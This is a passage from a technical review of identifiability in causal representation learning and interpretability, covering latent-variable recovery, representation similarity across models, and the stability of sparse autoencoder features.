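The left side depends only on the distributions of marks, which the school can estimate. It gives each student's mathematical ability directly, however complicated the exams are. If the school doesn't know the two distributions of ability, it still gets a variable that ranks students correctly, provided the ratio of their densities always rises or always falls with ability.

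The analyst has to know which two data sets come from interventions on the same latent variable. This is a strong requirement, since *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is equivalent to knowing which variable each intervention targets, apart from the variables' names. For only two latent variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues need no such pairs. Undisturbed data and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough, unless the distributions happen to match one another in a special way.

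They also prove that no further interventions could determine the variables' order or units. An analyst therefore can't predict by how many points an intervention will raise an ability. But the strength of an arrow doesn't depend on units if one measures it by how much cutting the arrow would change the joint distribution. In the rival exam model, the arrow from mathematical to verbal ability has a strength of 0.05 on this measure.

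### When only the environment changes

Conditions often differ between places or times even when nobody intervenes. Jin and Syrgkanis allow the strengths of all the arrows to change at once, as long as the graph and the mixing function stay the same. If the causal relations and the mixing are linear, $d$ sufficiently different environments are enough to identify the graph of $d$ latent variables, though the variables themselves remain partly mixed. This result requires the noise terms to have different distributions, at most one of which may be normal.

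Suppose that at school $k$, verbal ability is $v = a_k m + r$, where only the strength $a_k$ differs between schools. An analyst could replace $v$ by $v' = v + 2m$, which gives

$$v' = (a_k + 2)\,m + r$$

This has the same form and graph, and one adjustment to the loadings makes it fit the marks at every school. Data from a thousand schools would therefore not distinguish verbal ability from this mixture. A perfect intervention would, because it makes $v$ independent of $m$ while $v'$ still depends on $m$.

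In general, a variable can stay mixed with one of its direct causes if that cause also directly affects everything that the variable directly affects. In the example, verbal ability affects no other latent variable, so the condition holds. If verbal ability affected a third ability that mathematics didn't affect directly, the ambiguity would disappear. Replacing $v$ by $v'$ would then require a new arrow from mathematics to the third ability, and its strength would have to be exactly −2 times that of the arrow from $v'$ to the third ability at every school, a coincidence that the theorem excludes.

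Jin and Syrgkanis prove that nobody can remove this ambiguity without stronger assumptions or interventions. Ng and colleagues obtain the same result for curved mixing functions when the relations between latent variables are also curved and their noise is normally distributed. Their conditions require many environments, such as eight sufficiently different schools for two abilities with one arrow between them.

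| Result | Mixing function | Data required | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | linear | one perfect intervention per latent variable | order and scale |
| Lee and colleagues | linear | a few overlapping interventions, at two noise levels | order and scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | curved | one perfect intervention per latent variable | order and scale |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | curved | two perfect interventions per latent variable, in known pairs | order and the units of each variable |
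| Jin and Syrgkanis | linear | as many varied environments as latent variables | order, scale and mixing with certain causes |
| Ng and colleagues | curved | many varied environments | order, units and mixing with certain causes |

### A test with real light

Researchers normally test these methods on artificial data that tend to follow the methods' own assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) instead used a light tunnel, a device introduced in *The Causal Chambers* (2024). A lamp with red, green and blue brightness controls shines through two rotating polarisers towards a camera, and sensors record the light along the way. The three brightness levels and two polariser angles are the true causes, and the methods receive only the images and sensor readings.

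The physics is simple. Brightness in the images is roughly proportional to the lamp settings, except where the camera is overexposed, and the polarisers dim the light according to the squared cosine of the angle between them. An ordinary neural network trained on the correct settings can recover all five from the images.

Gamella and colleagues applied the method of Buchholz and colleagues to 60,000 images, 10,000 from the undisturbed system and 10,000 from an intervention on each setting. The mean correlation coefficient between the true and recovered causes was only 0.285, and five training runs produced very different graphs. On images from a noiseless simulation of the tunnel, the coefficient was 0.891. The method's implementation assumes that the same causes always give exactly the same image, but in the real tunnel the lamp flickers and the sensors add errors, so the failure doesn't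 contradict the theorem. However, any camera produces some noise, so a method that needs noiseless images will rarely work outside a simulation.

Two other methods had different problems. One looks for the causes that several sets of measurements share. It recovered the lamp's colours from the images and light sensors, but not the polarisers' angles, even though its inputs included almost perfectly accurate readings from angle sensors. The other method, CITRIS, uses sequences over time and a record of which cause somebody changed at each step. On average, its variables explained about 9 percent of the variation in the causes they were meant to represent, and only 12 percent on the noiseless images. Noise can't be the main reason for these failures. Gamella and colleagues reproduced experiments from the original papers and tried many training settings, but they couldn't determine whether false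 assumptions, poor training or too little data caused the failures.

A computer chose the settings and the relations between them, so the experiment tests assumptions about mixing, but not about how causes influence each other in nature. It covers only three methods, and newer ones may do better. *CausalVerse* (2025) is a larger test with about 200,000 images and 3 million video frames of simulated scenes whose causal variables are known. *CDFM* (2026) reports strong results on the light tunnel, but its program is given the variables and only has to find which ones affect which. This suggests that finding the variables is the harder part.

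### Concepts that always change together

Engineers can read and change every activation in a language model, which seems to make it a better subject than a cell or a light tunnel, but they can't intervene on a concept such as sentiment until they know which activations represent it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues match classes of identifiability to tasks, and argue that what researchers can identify depends on the variation available to them.

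Suppose that making a text more positive moves an activation by (2, 1), and that changing its topic from restaurants to films moves it by (1, 2). If every positive text in the data is about films and every negative one is about restaurants, a researcher sees only the combined shift of (3, 3). Any two shifts that add up to (3, 3) explain the data equally well. The researcher could split it into (3, 0) and (0, 3), for example, and call the first "sentiment", and nothing in the data would show the mistake. More texts of the same kind wouldn't help, but a few negative film reviews would, because comparing them with the negative restaurant reviews isolates the effect of topic.

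In *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues designed sparse shift autoencoders to use such differences. A sparse shift autoencoder describes the difference between the activations for two texts, rather than a single activation, using as few concept changes as possible. Several concepts may change at once, and they don't need labels. If the combinations of changed concepts vary enough, the method identifies those concepts up to order and scale. The researchers report that it separates even strongly correlated concepts. This is consistent with the example above, because such concepts still sometimes change separately.

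Researchers need this precision to steer the model. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) shows that when directions are identified only up to a linear map, moving along any one of them may change every concept. In the example, pushing the activation along (3, 0) to make a restaurant review more positive would also change its topic, because (3, 0) equals twice the sentiment shift minus the topic shift.

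To check the method, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues correlated the directions that different training runs found, which tests statistical but not structural identifiability.

### Three kinds of claim about refusal

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues also use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of evidence, which has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from a lower rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

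At the level of association, a researcher finds that some activations predict whether the model will refuse, but this does not show that they cause the refusal. An earlier layer might detect a rude tone, which both changes these activations and leads to the refusal by another route.

A researcher can test whether particular activations affect refusal by replacing them and measuring how often the model then refuses. If the rate changes, the activations affect refusal under the conditions tested. Other parts of the network may have the same effect, so the experiment doesn't show that these activations are the only mechanism. It also doesn't show that the intervention would work against a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals.

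A counterfactual claim is about a single case, for example that the model would have refused a particular successful jailbreak if a certain activation had been different. An average effect across prompts can't establish such a claim. Suppose an intervention raises the refusal rate from 40 to 70 percent. It may have changed the responses to 30 percent of all prompts from answers to refusals and left the rest alone, or it may have changed 50 percent from answers to refusals and 20 percent from refusals to answers. The response to a given prompt could stay the same under the first possibility and change under the second.

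Counterfactual questions are easier to answer for networks than for patients or students, because an engineer can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and everything earlier held fixed. This directly shows what the model would have done if that activation had been different. It is harder to say what else should stay fixed when the question is about a concept, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues list as an open problem the conditions under which replacing activations answers such questions.

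A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Most papers don't state exactly what quantity they are estimating, so the study inferred the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes" or "mediates". A researcher who uses "encodes" to mean only "allows one to predict" would therefore count as overclaiming. This makes the result better evidence of unclear language than of false findings.

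### Judging a tool by its usefulness

Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs identifiable variables. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should judge methods by their performance on measurable tasks, chosen so that success would bring researchers closer to their real goal. This is sensible, because measures such as sparsity or reconstruction error give little evidence of whether a method explains a model. The approach has had successes, such as finding directions in activations that reliably induce refusal, and concepts from a chess program that improved grandmasters' play. If a direction can be used to stop a model from giving dangerous instructions, it may not matter whether the direction represents "harm", "refusal" or a mixture of both.

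Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal. They cite detectors built on sparse autoencoder features that failed on new kinds of data, and edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when somebody rephrased the question. In their view, researchers can use identifiability theory to work out in advance which assumption to check. For example, if sentiment and topic always changed together in training, researchers should expect a sentiment detector to fail on negative film reviews.

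A pragmatist could answer that researchers can simply test the detector on negative film reviews. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues accept that extensive testing partly solves the problem, and that nobody has yet shown that their framework predicts failures. The disagreement matters most when the tool will face conditions unlike any that researchers can test, such as a jailbreak that nobody has invented yet. Good test results then justify trusting the tool only to the extent that it depends on something that will stay the same. To find out whether it does, researchers need to know what the tool responds to.

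## Whether models that predict alike share the same internal variables

A finding about what one model responds to may not carry over to another model that predicts equally well. A fairly strong theorem addresses this question for the last layer of many networks, but much less is certain about inner layers, or about models whose predictions are close but not identical.

### Two networks with equal outputs

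Suppose a school uses a neural network to predict which of three courses a student will choose: physics, history or art. The network turns the student's records $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, called the embedding. It also stores a list of the same length, the unembedding $g(y)$, for each course $y$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the course's score, and the scores determine the probabilities:

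$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x) \cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x) \cdot g(y'))}$$

Many image classifiers and language models have this form. In a language model, $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is the next token, a word or piece of a word.

Let a student's embedding be (1, 2), and let the unembeddings be (1, 0) for physics, (0, 1) for history and (0, 0) for art. The scores are 1, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. Now take any invertible matrix $A$, multiply every embedding by $A$, and multiply every unembedding by the transpose of its inverse, $A^{-\top}$. The scores don't change:

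$$(A f(x))^{\top} (A^{-\top} g(y)) = f(x)^{\top} A^{\top} A^{-\top} g(y) = f(x)^{\top} g(y)$$

For example, with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

the student's embedding becomes (3, 2), and the unembeddings become (1, −1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The scores are again 1, 2 and 0. The same holds for every other student, so no record of their choices could distinguish the two networks.

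Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that networks of this form have no other freedom, as long as they meet a diversity condition. If two networks with embeddings of length $M$ give the same probabilities for every input, then the embeddings of one are an invertible linear map of the embeddings of the other. The proof compares the probabilities of two outputs, which cancels the sum in the denominator:

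$$\log \frac{p(y_a \mid x)}{p(y_b \mid x)} = \big(g(y_a) - g(y_b)\big) \cdot f(x)$$

For the student above, the log ratios of physics to art and of history to art are 1 and 2. Two networks that assign the same probabilities have the same log ratios. With $M$ suitable pairs of outputs, each network's embedding is the unique solution of $M$ linear equations whose left-hand sides are the log ratios for those pairs, so a linear map connects the two embeddings.

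The diversity condition ensures that suitable pairs exist. It requires $M$ linearly independent differences between unembeddings, and so at least $M + 1$ possible outputs. Three courses are enough for embeddings of length 2. If the school offered only physics and history, the probabilities would determine only one weighted sum of the embedding's two numbers. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible output tokens, far more than the length of its embeddings, so it can easily satisfy the condition. The two networks may have completely different architectures before the last layer.

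### What a linear map preserves

Researchers often look for a concept with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict it. A probe that works on one network's embeddings also works, with adjusted weights, on any invertible linear map of them. Such a map also keeps parallel directions parallel.

Lengths and angles can change, and so can which inputs are most alike. Suppose three students have embeddings (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1.2, 0). The second student is the first one's nearest neighbour. After multiplication by the matrix $A$ above, the embeddings are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1.2, 0), and the third student is nearest to the first. Both networks make the same predictions, so the predictions don't determine which students are most alike.

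*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and the requirement that embeddings have the same length. It proves that two networks give the same probabilities exactly when an invertible linear map connects the parts of their representations that affect the scores. The other parts can differ in any way. For example, suppose the school's network adds a third number to each embedding, while the third entry of every unembedding is zero. That number affects no score, so one network could store the student's age there and another could store random noise.

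Certain linear properties therefore hold in all networks with the same predictions or in none, provided they depend only on the parts of the embeddings that affect predictions. For example, when a text is followed by the question "Is the text written in English?", a network divides its probability between "yes" and "no". If a linear probe can reproduce this division from one network's embedding of the text alone, some linear probe can do so in every network with the same predictions.

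A well-known example of parallelism is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" points in the same direction as the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Within the part of the unembeddings that affects the scores, this is true exactly when some nonzero constant $\beta$ satisfies

$$\log \frac{p(\text{easy} \mid s)}{p(\text{easiest} \mid s)} = \beta \log \frac{p(\text{lucky} \mid s)}{p(\text{luckiest} \mid s)}$$

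for every preceding text $s$. Parallelism in this sense is therefore a fact about the predictions. But the theorem applies equally to strings of random letters, so it doesn't establish that a shared direction stands for the superlative or for any other concept.

Researchers also see parallel lines when they plot the main principal components of entire representations, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Marconato and colleagues infer that the parts of the representations that don't affect the scores must be small in those networks. They suggest that the networks may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or that training favours some of the equivalent solutions over others.

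Roeder and colleagues tested their theorem on four sizes of GPT-2, using about 2,000 sentences. Correlations between the models were much stronger at the last layer than at three earlier layers, as expected from the theorem. This supports the theorem only indirectly, because the four models have embeddings of different lengths and don't make equal predictions. In experiments on small images, the linear similarity between two runs rose with training time, amount of data and network size.

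### When predictions are only nearly equal

Independent training runs practically never produce exactly equal probabilities. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over inputs:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p'(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence between two models' predictions is zero if the predictions are equal, and ordinary training amounts to reducing a network's KL divergence from the data distribution. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a tiny KL divergence between two models doesn't guarantee that their embeddings are nearly equal up to a linear map.

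One construction starts with a network whose unembeddings all have the same length $\rho$ but point in different directions. In two dimensions, the labels are like spokes of a wheel, and the embeddings of each label's inputs cluster around its spoke. A second network has the same spokes with the labels in a different order, and each cluster moves with its label. As $\rho$ grows, both networks become almost certain of the same label for each input, so the KL divergence between their predictions approaches zero. The clusters don't move as $\rho$ grows, and for suitable reorderings no linear map takes one arrangement to the other.

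In a simulation, raising $\rho$ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001, on a scale where 1 means that two sets of embeddings are linear maps of each other and 0 means that they are uncorrelated.

This can happen because the KL divergence gives little weight to improbable labels. Suppose two networks are almost certain that an image shows a dog. One gives "truck" a probability of one in a million and "ship" one in a billion, and the other swaps these two probabilities. The KL divergence between the networks for this image is 0.000007, but the log ratio of truck to ship is 6.9 in one and −6.9 in the other. Each network's embeddings have to produce its log ratio.

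Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar reordering in real training. They repeatedly trained a network with two-dimensional embeddings to sort photographs into ten classes. In one run, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another they lay between automobiles and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This is evidence that equally good networks can have different embeddings. However, the two networks' predictions also differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so the result doesn't show that networks with nearly equal predictions can have different embeddings. Two dimensions also force the ten classes into something like a ring, while most networks have hundreds of dimensions in which to arrange them.

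Networks with similar predictions do have similar embeddings if the measure of similarity gives enough weight to improbable labels. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on how much the difference between two networks' rescaled log probabilities varies across inputs and labels. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ and the embeddings have $M$ dimensions, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $2M\varepsilon$. For two-dimensional embeddings, the bound is informative when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.25. For the smallest GPT-2, whose embeddings have 768 dimensions, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.0007. Even the small photograph classifiers weren't close enough for the bound to be informative. In a simpler task with artificial data, widening the networks from 16 to 256 units per layer made both their predictions and their representations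 more similar.

A simpler distance appears in a follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. Let $u(x)$ be the list of scores for all labels, shifted so that they average zero. The squared logit distance is the average squared difference between two networks' scores, and it limits how far the mean canonical correlation can fall:

$$d^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert u(x) - u'(x) \rVert^2, \qquad m_{\mathrm{CCA}} \ge 1 - \frac{d^2}{M\mu}$$

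Here $\mu$ is the smallest variance of the first network's scores along any of the $M$ directions in which they vary. A small KL divergence implies a small logit distance only if neither network ever gives a label a probability below some $\tau$, which must be less than 1/3. In that case

$$d^2 \le \frac{4 (\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\, \mathrm{KL}$$

With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of one millionth would allow a squared logit distance of 23.

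The difference matters in distillation, where engineers train a small "student" network to copy a larger one's predictions, usually by reducing the KL divergence. In an experiment on images with labelled attributes, linear probes for those attributes performed very badly on the embeddings of a student trained this way. A student trained to match the scores kept much more of the original's linear structure. A probe therefore may not detect a concept in a distilled copy that was found in the large model, even if the copy makes almost the same predictions.

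### Inner layers

These results cover only the last layer before the scores. Inner layers can differ more between models that predict alike, because a network could apply any reversible function to its activations at one layer and undo it at the next. Nelson and colleagues limit these differences with an assumption about the rest of the network.

Split a network into a function $f$, which computes the activations of an inner layer, and a function $g$, which turns them into the output. Nelson and colleagues assume that all the best-trained networks produce the same outputs, and that $g$ is locally bi-Lipschitz. This means that for nearby activations $a$ and $b$,

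$$\frac{1}{1+L}\lVert a - b \rVert \le \lVert g(a) - g(b) \rVert \le (1+L)\lVert a - b \rVert$$

In other words, $g$ never stretches or shrinks small distances by more than a factor of $1 + L$. The inner layers of any two such networks then agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

$$\varepsilon = c_D \sqrt{2L + L^2}\;\Delta$$

where $c_D$ and $\Delta$ don't depend on the network.

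If $L$ is zero, $g$ preserves small distances exactly. Both networks have the same outputs, so nearby inputs must be equally far apart in both inner layers, and the layers can differ only by a rigid movement. The guarantee weakens quickly as $L$ grows. The square root is 0.14 when $L$ is 0.01, 0.46 when it is 0.1 and 1.73 when it is 1.

This condition is hard for a classifier to meet. Photographs of two different dogs may produce quite different activations at an inner layer but almost the same output, so $g$ shrinks the distance between them to nearly nothing and $L$ is huge. Autoencoders, which learn to rebuild their input, are better candidates because they can't discard such differences. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test, but argue that common training techniques push networks towards meeting it.

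The first test of the theorem used small autoencoders for handwritten digits, with an activation function that made it possible to control how much the decoder distorts distances. Pairs of runs agreed more closely when the measured distortion was smaller, as the theorem predicts.

Nelson and colleagues then compared pairs of larger trained networks and measured the average error that remained after the best alignment, as a share of the diameter of the space. For two pairs of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of their input, the errors were 10 and 11 percent with a rigid movement and 5 and 4 percent with a linear map, so stretching accounted for much of the mismatch. For two runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the errors were 15 percent with a rigid movement and 13 percent with a linear map. An average error of 13 percent is not small, although they call the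 linear alignment of language models excellent. For Pythia, they were also testing the older theorem about linear maps, so this comparison provides little evidence about the inner layers of language models.

Even a perfect rigid alignment between two networks' activations leaves the axes undetermined. Nelson and colleagues therefore ran linear ICA on each network separately to see whether it would find matching axes in both. ICA closed between 25 and 59 percent of the gap in alignment between reordering the original coordinates and applying the best rigid transformation. This suggests that the activations have some preferred axes that separate runs share.

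### Agents with different latent variables

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may use different latent variables to explain them. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, no matter which one Bob uses.

They divide the observations into at least two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and assume that each agent's latent variable $\Lambda$ accounts for all the dependence between the parts. This condition is called mediation:

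$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

A latent variable is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to work out its value:

$$\Lambda = h_1(X_1) = h_2(X_2)$$

Suppose someone tears a coloured card in two and writes a random digit on each half. The colour is a natural latent variable, because both halves show it and they have nothing else in common. Bob might use a more complicated variable, such as the colour together with the left-hand digit, but the colour is still a function of it. If Alice used the colour and the left-hand digit, her variable would satisfy mediation but not redundancy, because the right half doesn't show that digit. Bob might then use only the colour, which doesn't determine Alice's variable.

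The general proof starts from the fact that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given Bob's latent variable. Alice's variable can be computed from either one, so for any value of Bob's variable, the two results are independent but always equal. That is possible only if they are constant, so Bob's value determines Alice's.

Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable is a function of Bob's in both cases only if each part alone determines it. So, given mediation, her latent variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. If Bob's is natural too, each is a function of the other, but they may still use different units or labels.

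Many sets of observations have no useful natural latent variable. In the exam example without luck, the teacher's two abilities together satisfy mediation, but the physics mark alone is not enough to work out both. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is a better example of a natural latent variable. Any sizeable region gives nearly the same estimate of it, and the detailed states of distant regions are nearly independent given the temperature.

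Such examples satisfy the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also bound the error. They measure the uncertainty that remains about Alice's variable when one knows Bob's in bits of entropy, where an even chance between two values counts as 1 bit:

$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) \le \varepsilon_{\mathrm{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{red}}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{med}}$ is the error in mediation for Bob's variable, and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{red}}$ is the error in redundancy for Alice's. For example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Bob's variable is the bias, and Alice's is which side was in the majority in the first batch. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about that majority, which is $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{red}}$. The batches are exactly independent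 given the bias, so $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{med}}$ is zero, and someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of average uncertainty about the majority.

The majority isn't natural, since coins that land heads 60 percent and 90 percent of the time both usually give a majority of heads. The bias comes closer, but a finite number of flips can't determine its exact value. Rounding the bias coarsely makes it easier to recover from each batch but leaves the batches slightly dependent, and fine rounding has the opposite effect.

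It also matters how the observations are divided, because the bound gets worse as the number of parts grows. For 1,000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 and the last 500 as two parts rather than making each roll its own part. A more serious limitation is that the agents' predictions must agree exactly. The guarantee can fail when predictions differ slightly, and those of real models always do.

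### Do separately trained models converge?

Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to end up using natural latent variables where they exist. Limits on how much information a system can pass on favor the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, and the need to cope with missing inputs favors tracking whatever is redundant. This is a conjecture about training, not part of their theorem. In support, they note that engineers can successfully merge separately trained networks.

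The best-known claim of this kind is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, from Huh and colleagues in 2024. They proposed that as networks grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. In their measurements, larger models had more similar representations.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why larger models can look more similar than they are. First, many similarity scores, like the mean correlation coefficient, rise by chance when the embeddings have many dimensions relative to the number of samples. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. That is the best of 144 comparisons for two 12-layer models and the best of 2,304 for two 48-layer models.

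To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeated the calculation many times on shuffled data, in which, for example, images no longer matched their captions. They counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure then disappeared. The similarity between image and text models remained significant for which items are close neighbours, but not for how far apart those neighbours are.

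This comparison changes both the scale and the type of information measured, since the measures of overall structure depend on distances, while the neighbour measure depends only on which points are near each other. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) therefore compares relations and distances separately at both the local and the global scale. Its subtitle summarises the result as "Structure over Geometry".

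The linear identifiability theorem can't explain the agreement about neighbours. An image model and a text model don't predict the same outputs, and even equal outputs wouldn't determine the neighbours, as the example of the three students showed. The agreement must have another cause, such as similar training data, similar training methods or real regularities in the world.

### Why agreement would not show truth

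Models that share a bias in their data can agree and still be wrong, as can training runs that share a false assumption. People tend to photograph and write about cows in fields, so an image model and a text model may both place cows close to grass in their representations, even though grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow. Roeder and colleagues warn that a network may reproduce social biases from its data in every training run, and that this consistency can give those biases "a false veneer of certified objectivity".

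A natural latent variable can also be an artefact. In large biological experiments, researchers photograph cells on many plates, and differences in staining or microscopes affect every image from a plate. Suppose two images from the same plate have only these technical effects in common. A variable that records the effects is natural for that pair, and every agent that explains the pair must represent the variable in some form. A biologist, however, would want to remove it.

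Nelson and colleagues add assumptions about how the data are generated to show when models that agree also recover the true factors. They assume that the true factors are independent and not normally distributed, and that the process that turns them into data nearly preserves distances. If an autoencoder then reconstructs the data perfectly, linear ICA on its latent variables nearly recovers the true factors, up to order and sign. A white square sliding across a black image is one process that nearly preserves distances, because each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is.

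Nobody can check these assumptions for cells, so Nelson and colleagues tested a consequence of them. They applied linear ICA to a large autoencoder for microscope images, trained classifiers to recognise cells in which researchers had altered a gene, and tested the classifiers on plates left out of training. For the gene MTOR, ICA raised the score from 0.663 to 0.705, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rescaling step of ICA alone gave 0.690, and rescaling followed by a random rotation gave 0.679, so the choice of axes made some difference. The improvement is modest, but comparing training runs could not have provided this evidence.

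## Whether features and circuits found in trained networks are unique

Even within a single trained network, the features researchers find may not be unique. Researchers usually find them by training a second model, a sparse autoencoder, on the network's activations. If they trained the autoencoder again on the same network, they might find different features.

### Rewriting an activation as a sum

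A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a code $z$, a long list of numbers that are nearly all zero. The decoder multiplies each number by its dictionary entry and adds up the results:

$$z = \sigma(W(x - b)), \qquad \hat x = Dz + b$$

The columns of $D$ are the dictionary entries, each a vector of length 1. The function $\sigma$ makes the code sparse. The common TopK version keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The older ReLU version sets negative numbers to zero and relies on a penalty during training to keep the positive ones few and small. Training adjusts $W$, $D$ and $b$ until $\hat x$ is close to $x$.

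Suppose activations consist of two numbers, and a dictionary contains the entries (1, 0), which is active on texts about food, and (0, 1), which is active on texts in French. A French recipe with activation (5, 4) gets the code "5 times food plus 4 times French". Real dictionaries have many more entries than an activation has numbers, so suppose this one also contains (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The recipe's activation is also 4.47 times the third entry plus 2.24 times the fourth. Both codes use two entries and rebuild the activation up to rounding, but they have no entry in common.

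Two training runs can therefore learn different dictionaries, or learn the same dictionary and still produce different codes. To compare dictionaries, researchers pair the entries as they do for the mean correlation coefficient, but use cosine similarity instead of correlation. This similarity is 1 for two entries that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. To compare codes, they can divide the number of entries active in both runs by the number active in either. In the recipe example, the dictionaries are identical, but the codes have no active entries in common.

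### Training again with another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each had about 33,000 features, and both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random seed differed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same feature in the other run, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. The two runs shared 42 percent of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Even with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 percent of a run's features appeared in no other run.

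Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in the other run responded to characters inside longer words. A single run therefore misses features that a researcher would want to know about. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

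Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, are more optimistic. They start from a classical theorem about dictionaries in which no two codes with at most $k$ active entries give the same activation. (The dictionary in the recipe example fails this condition.) If two such dictionaries both reproduce a sufficiently varied set of activations exactly, they are the same up to the order and scale of their entries. Sparsity can therefore determine a dictionary even when it has more entries than an activation has numbers. But for a dictionary of $d$ entries, the theorem's set of activations has $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ members. With 4,096 entries and 40 active at a time, that number has nearly 200 digits, so experiments are needed to find out whether real dictionaries agree.

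Song and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 entries on 500 million tokens of Pythia-160M activations and found an average similarity of about 0.80 between runs. They chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so this is closer to a best case than a typical one. Agreement also depended on how often a feature was active. The rarest features, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51, and the most common had 0.96.

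Simulations with known features showed that a dictionary of the wrong size reduces agreement between runs. With twice as many entries as true features, each run recovered the true features well (0.95), but agreement between runs was only 0.77. Several entries can then represent the same feature, and these entries differ between runs.

### Unstable features in a stable region

When a feature doesn't reappear in a second run, that run may have missed it or may have described the same region of activation space with different axes. To distinguish these cases, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about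 75 percent of the other runs. Roughly half of the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of them, and about 10 percent reappeared in 5 percent or fewer.

Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. They chose this ratio because unstable features are active less often. Automatic labels for the unstable features were also more likely to refer to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

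Individual unstable features changed from run to run, but the space they spanned changed much less. The main directions among one run's unstable features also closely approximated those of another. The teacher and her colleague disagreed in a similar way when they described the same plane with different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues produced the effect deliberately with artificial activations in 32 dimensions, built from 80 features in general position and 20 that lay in one plane. The runs found the 80 almost perfectly. They also recovered the plane, but the 20 features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

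In GPT-2 the shared region is far larger than a plane. The effective dimension of the unstable features was about 60 percent of that of the activation space, compared with 80 percent for the stable ones. Knowing the region therefore narrows down an unstable feature only a little. Gerasimov and colleagues say they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

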